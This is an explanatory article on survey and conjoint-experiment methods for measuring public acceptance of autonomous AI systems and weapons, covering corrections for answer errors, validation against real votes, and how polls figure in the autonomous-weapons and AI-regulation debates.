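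Their design can show whether human oversight matters more for weapons than for judges, a question that an average over five domains leaves open. But with 375 people in each of the four groups, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in simple acceptance only if that difference were about 14 percentage points or more. The scenarios also mention no difference in results but don't say that the results are equal, so some respondents may still expect an AI judge to make more mistakes than a human one, or an autonomous weapon to make fewer.

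## Errors in answers and the gap between surveys and real decisions

Errors in survey answers usually make autonomy look less important than it is, because when people skip rows or tick the wrong box, their answers depend less on what the profiles say. Some biases, such as a wish to sound humane, can exaggerate its importance. Researchers can detect and partly correct several of these errors. It is harder to find out whether people would decide the same way outside a survey, since few people ever have to decide how much autonomy an AI system should have.

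### Inconsistent answers

One way to detect wrong answers is to ask the same question twice. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight published experiments in which people chose between two profiles. After five tasks, they repeated the first one with the left and right columns switched, so that someone who always picked the left profile would not look consistent. Respondents picked the same profile 73% to 81% of the time, depending on the study, while random choices would match 50% of the time. None of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question.

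Let τ be the chance that an answer is the opposite of what the person really prefers. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Solving for τ gives:

τ = [1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

If agreement is 75%, the square root is about 0.707 and τ is about 0.146, so roughly 15% of answers are wrong.

Suppose that 70% of people prefer a system that needs approval to one that acts alone, and that a share τ = 0.146 of answers are wrong. The survey would record a share of 0.70 × 0.854 + 0.30 × 0.146 ≈ 0.64 for the system that needs approval. Its lead shrinks from 40 points to 28 because each wrong answer moves a response from one side to the other. In general, errors multiply the AMCE by 1 − 2τ, which is 0.707 here. Researchers undo this by dividing by 0.707, so a measured effect of −0.14 becomes −0.20. To correct a share, they subtract τ before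 dividing, which gives (0.64 − 0.146) / 0.707 ≈ 0.70.

The correction widens the margin of error at least as much as it enlarges the effect, so it can't make an uncertain average effect significant. It also doesn't change trade-offs. If agreement in the British visa experiment was 75%, the 4-point effect of human involvement would become almost 6 points and the 18-point effect of accuracy would become about 25. People would still give up human involvement for about 4 points of accuracy. This relies on errors being equally common whatever the profiles contain, and Clayton and colleagues found little sign that they varied.

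The factor of 1.41 is closer to a minimum than a best guess, because any difference in how careful people are pushes the right factor higher. For example, agreement would also be 75% if half the respondents never made a mistake and the other half answered at random, but the measured effect would then be half the real one, and the right factor would be 2. That extreme is unlikely, since Clayton and colleagues found little evidence that inattention explained the low agreement. The check also can't detect mistakes that people make both times, such as reading "an officer can stop it" as "an officer approves each shot".

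Correcting for errors in answers can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose autonomy appears to lower a system's chance of being chosen by 12 points among younger respondents, whose repeated answers agree 70% of the time, and by 14 points among older ones, whose answers agree 82% of the time. The corrected effects are 19 points for the younger group and 17.5 for the older, so the younger group now appears to mind autonomy more. Younger respondents were often less consistent in the eight studies. Across 1,870 comparisons of effects between groups, the correction enlarged the difference in 82% of cases, shrank it in about 12% and reversed it in about 5%.

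Clayton and colleagues tested the factor only for choices between two profiles, so researchers can't apply it to the ratings from American adults and military officers described earlier. Random errors in ratings don't bias the results if they average out to zero, but they may not on a five-point scale, where someone whose real answer is 5 can only err downward.

The 15% error rate also doesn't fit the 2022 drone experiment, although respondents there did choose between two options. Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. If 15% of answers had been wrong, about 15% would have chosen it even if nobody wanted it. Errors must have been rarer in that experiment, perhaps because respondents made one decision about a simple scenario.

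If researchers have already collected conjoint data without a repeated task, they can borrow an agreement rate from a similar study. They can also measure how agreement between a person's answers rises as pairs of tasks become more alike, then extrapolate to identical tasks. In the eight studies, the extrapolated rate was close to the rate measured with a repeated task.

### Inattention and shortcuts

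Respondents who don't read the autonomy row can't react to it, so their answers pull its estimated effect toward zero. Many researchers try to identify them with attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. How many people fail depends heavily on the check. When Aklin and colleagues asked respondents to select the second option in a list, 1.3% failed, and dropping them changed the estimates by 0.003 on average. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents had to read a longer question to find the instruction, and only 61% passed. The effects were slightly stronger among those who passed.

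Dropping everyone who fails an attention check doesn't fully solve the problem, because careless people sometimes pass by luck and careful people sometimes fail by mistake. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, propose using three separate checks. They assume that, among equally attentive people with the same background, passing one check is unrelated to passing another, so any tendency to pass or fail checks together must come from differences in attention. From these patterns, they estimate how reliable each check is and what share of people were paying attention. They then assume that the text had no effect on inattentive people, and divide the average effect by the attentive share to estimate the effect on attentive people.

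One test of the correction for inattentive respondents used an experiment in which 376 people read about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. Stressing public safety instead of free speech lowered support for allowing the rally by 36 points among all respondents and by 40 points among those who passed all four checks. The corrected estimate was 48 points, which implies that about three-quarters of respondents were attentive. The confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the size of the correction is uncertain. Researchers shouldn't combine this correction with the one for inconsistent answers, because careless answers also lower the agreement between repeated tasks.

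The timing of a check also matters. Someone who has just read about a program killing villagers may be more alert than someone who has read about a pilot doing so. If researchers then drop everyone who fails a check placed after the vignette, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. This may be why the doubling at equal risk in the 2022 drone experiment did not hold up without the people who misremembered the risk. Placing checks before the profiles avoids this problem, though it may make people read more carefully than they normally would.

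Some respondents take shortcuts when choosing between options. In *Does fare communication format matter?* (2026), an experiment on public transport prices, 11.3% of respondents picked the same option in all eight tasks. Leaving them out hardly changed the main results. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time. Random placement keeps this habit from favoring any attribute, but people who choose by position alone still dilute the effects. If they account for the whole gap between 55.8% and 44.2%, they made about 12% of the choices and shrank every effect by about 12%.

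Respondents who give the same answer to every yes-or-no question may still be answering carefully. A pacifist, for example, may read every word and reject all ten weapons. Researchers who exclude such respondents would remove sincere opponents and overstate public support for the weapons.

### The order of rows and topics

People may give more weight to the row they read first. The estimated effect of autonomy could therefore be too large if it is always at the top of the table, or too small if it is always at the bottom, where tired readers may miss it. The usual remedy is to randomize the order of the rows for each respondent but keep it the same across tasks, so that respondents don't have to search for each attribute again. Clayton and colleagues note that researchers can record the order as a variable, which lets them test whether autonomy matters more in some positions.

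Some rows can't move freely. In the invented design, "When it had the right target, it completed the mission 90% of the time" makes sense only after the sentence about wrongful identifications, so researchers could move the two sentences as a pair.

The order of topics can also affect answers. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, each respondent judged proposals about workplaces, policing and warfare in random order. The preference for government over company control averaged only about 3 points, but it was 4 points stronger for the second topic than for the first. The preference for safety over innovation did not change significantly. A study that always asked about surveillance before weapons could mistake an effect of order for a difference between missions.

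### Socially desirable answers

Respondents may say what they think a decent person would say. In surveys about autonomy, the direction of this bias depends on who is answering. Members of the public may feel they ought to oppose machines that kill, which would make their answers exaggerate their dislike of autonomy. In an army whose leaders are promoting AI, officers may feel they ought to trust it. Lushenko expects this social pressure to be powerful in the military because leaders set the norms that subordinates follow.

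Conjoint tables are supposed to make it easier for people to express preferences they might otherwise hide, because they can attribute their choice to another feature in the table. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political researchers, gives the example of respondents who would not openly say that they prefer male immigrants but may feel comfortable choosing a male profile. Similarly, someone who picks the gun that fires on its own can cite its lower error rate as the reason.

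Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2021), in *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, tested this in studies of environmental conservation and congressional candidates. All the attributes varied in one version, while in another the two profiles differed only in the sensitive attribute, so a choice revealed the reason for it. A control condition accounted for the extra attention that people pay to the only row that differs. Varying all the attributes could reduce the bias by about two-thirds of the size of the sensitive attribute's effect, or 8 points if the effect were 12. The share of the bias removed is unknown because nobody knows how much remained. Horiuchi and colleagues call the results exploratory and somewhat dependent on the statistical model.

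Tables probably help respondents answer candidly, but the evidence is thin and doesn't concern AI. The 2022 drone experiment made it harder than a table would to hide a preference about autonomy, because the scenario included little information about how the drones differed apart from who chose the target. When the autonomous drone was also safer for civilians, respondents had a respectable reason to choose it. Some of the large increase in support could have come from people who had never objected to autonomy but hadn't wanted to say so.

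### Guessing what the researchers want

Respondents who work out the hypothesis may try to confirm it. If they suspect that researchers expect them to fear autonomous weapons and answer accordingly, their answers would exaggerate the effect of autonomy.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether people who are told a study's hypothesis give answers that confirm it. They repeated five well-known experiments in surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. Some respondents received a hint, some read the full hypothesis, and some read that the researchers expected the opposite result. None of this made people more likely to confirm what they had been told. Offering 25 cents for supporting the hypothesis sometimes changed the results, but the researchers detected no change when they pooled all the experiments. One of the five was a small conjoint with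 only two attributes, whose purpose should have been fairly easy to guess.

Many people didn't take in the information, which weakens the test. In the first two surveys, stating the hypothesis raised the share who could later identify it by only about 10 to 22 percentage points. If 20% of people became aware of it and each shifted their answer by 10 points, the average would move by 2 points. Even so, ordinary experiments reveal much less about their hypotheses than these did, so a wish to please the researcher is unlikely to explain a large autonomy effect. Researchers who still worry about this could tell a random part of the sample what the study is about and compare the results.

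### Surveys and real votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and then voted in secret. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used these votes to test survey designs. In 2014, they recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and showed them imaginary applicants with the attributes from the leaflets. They based the main comparison on people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. They also gave one version of the survey to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

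Each gap below is the difference, in percentage points, between an attribute's effect in the survey and its effect in the real votes. The last column gives the share of respondents who accepted every applicant they saw.

| Survey design | Average gap | Largest gap | Accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in text, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 63% |
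| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| One applicant in text | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one (university sample) | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

Real voters were 15 to 19 points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best design reproduced this almost exactly. The single-text design found no clear effect of origin, even though it looked most like the leaflets. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that comparing two people made respondents think harder. Respondents who made these comparisons spent about 60% more time on the tasks but were no more likely to complain about the survey's length or difficulty.

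Experiments that show one AI system at a time may therefore understate the effect of autonomy, while forced choices can overstate it. In the Swiss survey, forced choices greatly overstated the advantage of having been born in Switzerland, possibly because respondents needed some reason to choose between similar applicants. Respondents could easily use human approval in the same way to choose between similar AI systems. For the invented design, this suggests showing the systems in pairs but asking for a separate yes or no on each.

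Even the best design predicted that voters would reject 21% of the actual applicants, when they had rejected 37%. Estimates of the differences between attributes were much more accurate than estimates of the level of support. A finding that autonomy lowers support by 12 points is therefore more trustworthy than a finding that 48% of people would accept an autonomous weapon, so researchers should be careful about claiming majority support or opposition.

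There are good reasons to doubt that survey results about AI would match real decisions as closely as the Swiss results did. The Swiss respondents had already made this kind of decision using the same facts. Most people have never decided whether a weapon should need approval, and if they ever react to a real one, it will probably be after seeing news reports and pictures that a survey table leaves out. Swiss attitudes to immigration had also stayed fairly stable between the votes and the survey. The poor match in the university sample is another reason for doubt, since several studies of AI used convenience samples.

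### Choosing an AI teammate after working with it

People may also judge an AI system differently once they have worked with it. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 Americans played a computer game with AI agents, catching moving targets for a shared score. Each participant played with two of five agents and said which they preferred, once with few targets on the screen and once with many, with the order varied between participants.

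One agent pursued the most valuable targets it could reach and ignored what the human was doing. It had the highest score of any agent, but participants chose it only 20% of the time when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful. They chose another agent, which left the human's targets alone, 65% and 62% of the time, respectively, although the team scored about as well with either agent. Neither the human's score nor the agent's score clearly predicted which agent people preferred. People liked agents whose scores were close to their own and, when targets were scarce, agents that rarely took a target the person was chasing.

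All five agents acted without approval and differed in how much they took the human's plans into account, so this result doesn't show that people dislike autonomy. A conjoint table that listed only autonomy and accuracy would have left out this difference, and might have led researchers to expect people to choose the agent with the best score.

The experiment can't measure how far surveys differ from experience, because it had no group that chose between the agents from a description alone, though one would be easy to add. The game also had low stakes, and participants may have wanted to enjoy themselves as much as win. A patient choosing a surgical system would probably care more about results.

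### How quickly findings age

The 2022 drone experiment and the study of five AI uses both took place before ChatGPT's release, and Lushenko's article appeared more than two years after he surveyed the officers. Many people have since gained experience with AI, which may have changed how many mistakes they expect it to make.

This matters most for studies that don't state an error rate. In the invented public described earlier, 70% of people expected a high error rate from a system that acts alone, compared with 40% for one that needs approval, and autonomy lowered support by 25 points. That drop would shrink to 18 points if good experiences reduced the 70% to 50%, and grow to 32 points if accidents raised it to 90%. The controlled direct effect would average 16 points in all three cases, provided people's tastes stayed the same and they believed the stated rates.

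Recent trends don't show whether people now expect AI to make more or fewer errors. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of US adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, while the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Daily users were much more likely than others to say they understood the basics of AI, but they judged only 49% of factual statements about it correctly, compared with 48% for all respondents. Experience may therefore change the error rates people expect without making those expectations more accurate.

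Overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest barely changed and stood at 46% in 2026, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Party differences found in a 2022 experiment may therefore have reversed since. Reweighting the old data can't correct for this, because the members of each party have changed their views.

People still strongly oppose unsupervised decisions by AI. In the 2026 survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. These questions don't mention accuracy, so the answers are as ambiguous as those in the Gallup poll. Researchers could learn whether expectations have changed by repeating the 2022 drone experiment with the same wording, including the question asking people to guess each drone's risk.

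### Language models as respondents

Hung and colleagues advise against replacing human respondents with language models, although doing so would make it cheap to repeat these studies every few months. They tested five models on 13 setups from published conjoint studies, giving each simulated respondent the demographic details of a real one and the same profiles to judge.

The models did well on the easiest test, reproducing how often respondents chose profiles with a given feature. In every case tested, they failed to reproduce individual people's choices. Their typical error in estimating the size of an effect often exceeded 5 points, the median effect in a review of 15 well-known conjoint experiments. They did worse on differences between groups, and switching models often changed the estimates by more than sampling error.

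These results may even overstate how well the models perform, because their training data could have included the published findings. But Hung and colleagues avoided the most advanced models because of cost, so newer ones may do better.

Substituting language models for human respondents is especially risky when the subject is autonomy. A model trained on older text may miss a change like the recent party reversal. Developers also train models in how to talk about AI and human oversight, which could affect the models' answers to these questions. Models are more useful for testing a draft survey, for instance to find contradictory profiles before researchers pay people to read them.

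## How such experiments have been used in policy debates

Public opinion has an unusual role in the debate over autonomous weapons because a passage in the law of war appeals to the "public conscience". Campaigners cite polls as evidence of what that conscience requires, and researchers have used experiments to challenge or refine the polls. Examples of a government, court or negotiating body relying on one of these experiments are much harder to find.

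### The Martens Clause and the polls

Diplomats first put the Martens Clause into the 1899 Hague Convention to cover situations they had not foreseen. In a version later added to the Geneva Conventions, "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" still protect people whom no existing rule covers. In 2012, Human Rights Watch invoked the clause when it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that many people find the idea of them shocking. Millar and Moon report in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* that the clause also came up at UN meetings about these weapons in 2014 and 2015.

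Lawyers disagree about what the clause requires. A commenter on a blog post by Horowitz doubted that surveys can measure the public conscience at all, and suggested that the opinions of writers on international law might be a better guide.

Human Rights Watch had only anecdotal evidence that people were shocked by autonomous weapons, so Carpenter tested the claim in a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, reported in openDemocracy as *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* Asked how they felt about the trend toward using completely autonomous weapons in war, 55% were opposed, 26% were in favor and 18% were unsure. In addition, 53% supported a campaign for a ban. Half the respondents read about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots". The wording made almost no difference, but with 500 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference was about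 6 points.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, then commissioned larger polls. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61% of respondents in 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons in December 2018, up from 56% in 2017. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) reported that opposition in the next poll again averaged 61%, across 28 countries, and described views as almost unchanged. The campaign emphasized the increase since 2017 and noted that opposition had risen in 13 of the 26 countries surveyed in 2018. Human Rights Watch (2021) gave the total as 62% and acknowledged that the sample represented the general population in only 18 of the 28 countries.

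Campaigners used these figures to pressure particular governments. Amnesty International pointed out that 59% of respondents in Russia and 52% in the United States opposed autonomous weapons, although both governments had said they would not support negotiations for a new treaty. Human Rights Watch (2019) also publicized a YouGov poll that asked people in ten European countries whether their government should work toward an international ban.

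The American figures don't depend much on who commissioned the poll. Opposition was 55% in Carpenter's survey, 52% in the campaign's 2018 poll and 48% in the Gallup poll published in 2025, even though the questions differed.

But these totals don't show why people object. Carpenter asked respondents to explain their answers, and opponents most often said that machines can't match a human's judgment of a situation. She interprets the explanations as evidence of conscience, and many respondents did use moral language. Still, the most common reason is partly a prediction about performance, and someone who gives it might drop their objection to a machine with a better record than soldiers. Supporters mostly hoped to protect American troops. Few of them mentioned foreign civilians, according to an analysis of the survey on the political science site Good Authority.

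Carpenter also reports that opposition was highest among active-duty troops. But they make up only about 0.5% of American adults, so a sample of 1,000 would normally include about five.

### Horowitz's experiment

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, argued that opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context. He asked Americans whether they approved of the United States developing these weapons. One group read only a short definition. The other groups also read whether the weapons would be used for attack or to protect US personnel on ships and bases, and whether they would be more effective than the alternatives.

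In the group that read only the definition, 48% were opposed, 38% approved and 15% were unsure. Support was significantly higher when the weapons sounded more useful. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put autonomous weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

Carpenter responded on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that Horowitz had asked leading questions, and that all his added conditions concerned military usefulness. None of his respondents read that the weapons might malfunction, kill civilians or make wars more likely, although respondents in her own survey had raised such concerns. In her view, he had measured when people will set their moral concerns aside for practical reasons, rather than their conscience.

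She also noted that 50% of respondents remained strongly opposed after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. She didn't say which group this was, but the figure is slightly higher than the 48% in the group that read only the definition. If both figures are right, the favorable information persuaded undecided people but few opponents, and support in that group can't have exceeded 50%.

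In a longer reply, also on Duck of Minerva, Horowitz said he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He had tested whether context changes attitudes. If it does, he argued, opposition may not hold once governments start arguing for the weapons. He denied that all the conditions favored the weapons, since some respondents read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had not included a condition in which they were less effective, because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them without being told that, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was.

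This is a reasonable way to test how firm opposition is, but an experiment that includes only reasons to approve can't show whether support for autonomous weapons is equally fragile. Carpenter cites research by Sarah Kreps on polls about strikes by remotely piloted drones. Many of these polls presented the strikes as legal and effective. Support fell when the questions left out those assumptions, and fell further when they mentioned civilian casualties.

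The experiment also couldn't measure the effect of autonomy, because every version described an autonomous weapon. Suppose that a study with a human-controlled weapon for comparison produced these invented levels of support:

| | Effectiveness not stated | Described as highly effective |
|---|---|---|
| Human approves each shot | 60% | 75% |
| Weapon acts alone | 40% | 55% |

A study with only the second row would find that effectiveness raises support for the autonomous weapon by 15 points, to a majority. Adding the first row shows that people support any weapon more when it works well, and that autonomy still lowers support by 20 points.

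Millar and Moon illustrate a related problem with an imaginary technology, the "phased cyclotron." If a poll asked whether the government should use phased cyclotrons to guard against terrorism, people could say yes without knowing what they were, because they want protection from terrorists. Millar and Moon are therefore wary of questions that mention a mission many technologies could perform, such as guarding against terrorism or protecting troops. They are also skeptical of asking the same question about two technologies, since people might think only about the mission both times. But if people read the descriptions carefully and gave the same answers about human-controlled and autonomous weapons, that would be useful to know, because it would mean that autonomy mattered little to them in that mission.

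### First reactions and judgments under stated conditions

Carpenter's survey recorded people's reactions to a brief description, while Horowitz's experiment recorded their judgments under conditions he specified. Which better represents the public conscience is partly a legal question that no survey can settle, but the choice can greatly change the result. In the 2022 drone experiment, telling respondents that the autonomous drone posed a much lower risk to civilians raised the share who chose it from 7% to about 66%. A campaigner could accurately cite the first figure and a manufacturer the second.

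I think the right measure depends on the decision. Diplomats considering a ban before anyone knows how the weapons will perform have good reason to look at people's first reactions, because expectations of mistakes are part of the case for caution. The Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol also requires states to check whether a new weapon would violate international law. Test results may be available by the time a government does this review, and a survey that describes them would then be more informative than one that leaves respondents to imagine them.

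A judgment that depends on the conditions described in a survey can still be a moral one. Horowitz argues that nothing in the Martens Clause excludes weighing costs and benefits, and Carpenter herself treats support for autonomous weapons as moral when people believe the weapons would spare civilians. Horowitz and Maxey later found that some views people hold on moral grounds about the weapons depend on outcomes. People who change their minds after reading about outcomes may therefore be following their consciences. But this is hard to tell from an experiment in which respondents read only about military effectiveness and the safety of their own side's troops.

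### Conduct in war

Conjoint experiments can vary moral and military considerations together, so researchers don't have to emphasize one over the other. Dill and Schubiger used one in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* (2021) to test whether Americans' views on attacks resemble the law of war. In August 2017, 3,000 respondents read that the United States had invaded an imaginary country called Esor. Some read that terrorists there were about to attack the United States, others that there was no such threat, and others nothing about a threat. Respondents then judged five pairs of attacks and five pairs of overall war strategies.

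People were 31 percentage points less likely to choose an attack that would kill about 2,000 civilians than one that would kill at most two. They were 20 points more likely to choose an attack if its contribution to victory was crucial rather than insignificant. Even when the number of deaths was stated, they preferred targeting a military commander to targeting a civilian official by about 8 points. These preferences match two legal rules, one against targeting civilians and one requiring armies to minimize civilian deaths. Few respondents could have been applying the rules deliberately, since only 7% said they knew a lot about them.

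Another legal rule, proportionality, allows more unavoidable civilian deaths when an attack has greater military value. If people reasoned this way, deaths would matter less in more valuable attacks, but Dill and Schubiger found no clear interaction of this kind. They had about 1,900 profiles for each combination of deaths and military value, so they could easily have missed a 5-point interaction.

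The results also depended on whose lives were at stake. When people compared war strategies, 20,000 American military casualties reduced support about as much as 3 million foreign civilian casualties. This matters for the dispute over Horowitz's experiment because one of his conditions was protecting American troops, which is probably among the most persuasive arguments for any weapon to an American respondent.

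### Arms exports

In *Deontological and consequentialist preferences towards arms exports*, Rudolph, Freitag and Thurner (2023) studied how many people refuse something regardless of its results, a question that often comes up in debates about conscience. Between October 2020 and January 2021, they asked 6,617 people in France and Germany to compare and rate hypothetical arms deals that varied in nine attributes, including the buyer's human rights record, whether the buyer was at war, and the economic benefits to the seller.

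Someone may reject every deal because none met their standards, not because they oppose arms exports on principle. So the researchers also gave people a written example of a deal with favorable terms and asked for their reasons. About 15% of those who saw this example rejected it and had also rated every deal in the conjoint 3 or lower out of 7. About three-quarters of these people objected to arms exports as such, or roughly 11% of everyone who saw the example. Under a stricter definition requiring the lowest possible rating for every deal, the share was about 7%. Rudolph and colleagues put the share of principled opponents at 10% to 15%.

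To adapt this method to autonomy, researchers could look for people who accept some systems that need human approval but reject every system that acts alone. They could then show these people an autonomous system with an excellent record in a defensive mission and ask why they accept or reject it. This would let researchers estimate how many people would refuse autonomy at any level of performance, which they can't learn from a trade-off rate between autonomy and errors.

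Most respondents weighed the details of each deal. They were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a deal if the buying country tortured and persecuted dissidents than if it respected human rights. Raising the profit from 1 million to 1 billion euros made them 7 points more likely to choose it, and the number of jobs at stake hardly mattered.

Rudolph and colleagues argue that their results predict real opinion because they match German polls. After the 2022 invasion, German opinion on arming Ukraine went from about two-thirds opposed to about two-thirds in favor. But in the experiment, people were slightly less willing to sell arms to a country under attack than to a country at peace. The invasion also changed many other things, including what Germany's allies were doing, so the polls can't be used to test the effect of any single attribute.

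### Rules for AI

Studies of AI regulation are closer to the choices that legislators face, though those described below did not vary how much the AI decides without human approval. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, asked 932 people in Germany, the UK, India, Chile and China which of two algorithms the government should prohibit. The algorithms varied in their effects on jobs, use of personal data, transparency, discrimination, field of use and the kinds of choices they made.

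A high risk of unemployment made people more likely to prohibit an algorithm in all five countries, by 7 to 15 points. The effect of collecting data without consent varied more between countries. It raised the chance of prohibition by 22 points in Germany and 14 in the UK but had no clear effect in Chile. The algorithm's field of use had no significant effect, but each country had only about 190 respondents on average, so the study could have missed differences of 5 or 6 points. The Indian sample was also mostly urban, educated and male. And because everyone had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, the choices don't show whether people want any ban at all.

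The seven-country study described earlier, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in July 2026 and had much larger samples. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that aimed to protect people's safety than proposals that aimed to promote innovation. This figure understates the preference in a direct comparison, because it includes pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, respondents chose the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time.

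Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current AI policy systematically differs from what citizens want, especially in the United States. The evidence for this is mixed. Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation and government rules to company rules, but they had no clear preference between national and international regulation, so a national approach doesn't go against their wishes. Proposals to promote innovation also received average ratings above the midpoint in the pooled results. And respondents never learned how much innovation they would lose for a given gain in safety, which is the trade-off legislators have to make.

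*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization. The survey used ordinary questions instead of a conjoint, and 78% of respondents rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, more respondents chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership.

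Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have distrusted every option. They also take the answers as evidence of who should oversee AI, although respondents were asked who should run it. Someone might trust a company to run a system because a government agency oversees it. A conjoint experiment could separately vary who runs a system, who oversees it, and whether a human must approve its decisions.

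### Who has relied on the results

There appear to be few documented cases of governments, courts or negotiating bodies using these experiments. The UN meetings in 2014 and 2015 are evidence that participants took the Martens Clause seriously, but not that they relied on a survey experiment to interpret it. The campaign aimed its polls at governments, several of which continued to oppose a treaty.

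The clearest example of a political leader citing public opinion comes from the study of arms exports and concerns ordinary support for a policy. In April 2022, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, welcomed Germany's growing willingness to help and called it logical because most Germans supported it. Even this example doesn't show that public opinion changed German policy, since the government and the public changed their positions at around the same time.

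Most claims that these experiments matter for policy come from the researchers who ran them. Dill and Schubiger suggest that democracies may need to follow certain laws of war to keep public support. Lundgren and Tallberg write that governments may need to shift toward safety, and Sargent and colleagues expect little resistance in principle to oversight of advanced AI. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has shown that a legislature or ministry acted on them.

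### Judging the claim that people accept autonomy if it works

Policymakers may still hear that the public accepts autonomous systems if they work. Horowitz's experiment and the 2022 drone experiment both seem to support this claim, so policymakers would benefit from knowing what evidence it would need.

The study should have compared autonomous systems with human-controlled ones that perform equally well. Otherwise, it may only show that people prefer effective systems. It should also have covered the mission and target in question, since respondents may accept a system that shoots down missiles but reject one that attacks people.

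"Works" should be defined with a number and a standard of comparison. Respondents might accept a weapon that hits fewer civilians than a pilot would but reject one that only completes more missions. Policymakers should also ask whether any real system has achieved the stated performance and whether respondents believed the figures. If nobody can demonstrate that performance, the more relevant result is support for the system when the survey gives no performance record.

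In the claim that the public "accepts" an AI system, "accepts" should refer to the share of people who would allow that specific system when asked a question that lets them reject it. A forced choice can't show this, and neither can an average effect, which may be positive even when most people object. A narrow majority is also weak evidence, because even the best survey design in the Swiss citizenship study greatly underestimated how many applicants voters had rejected.

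The policymaker should also ask how many people rejected the system at every level of performance, and why. If 15% would refuse it whatever its record, better test results won't change their minds. The study should also report support at poor levels of performance as well as good ones. If support falls below half at the system's error rate in testing, the study is evidence against deploying it.
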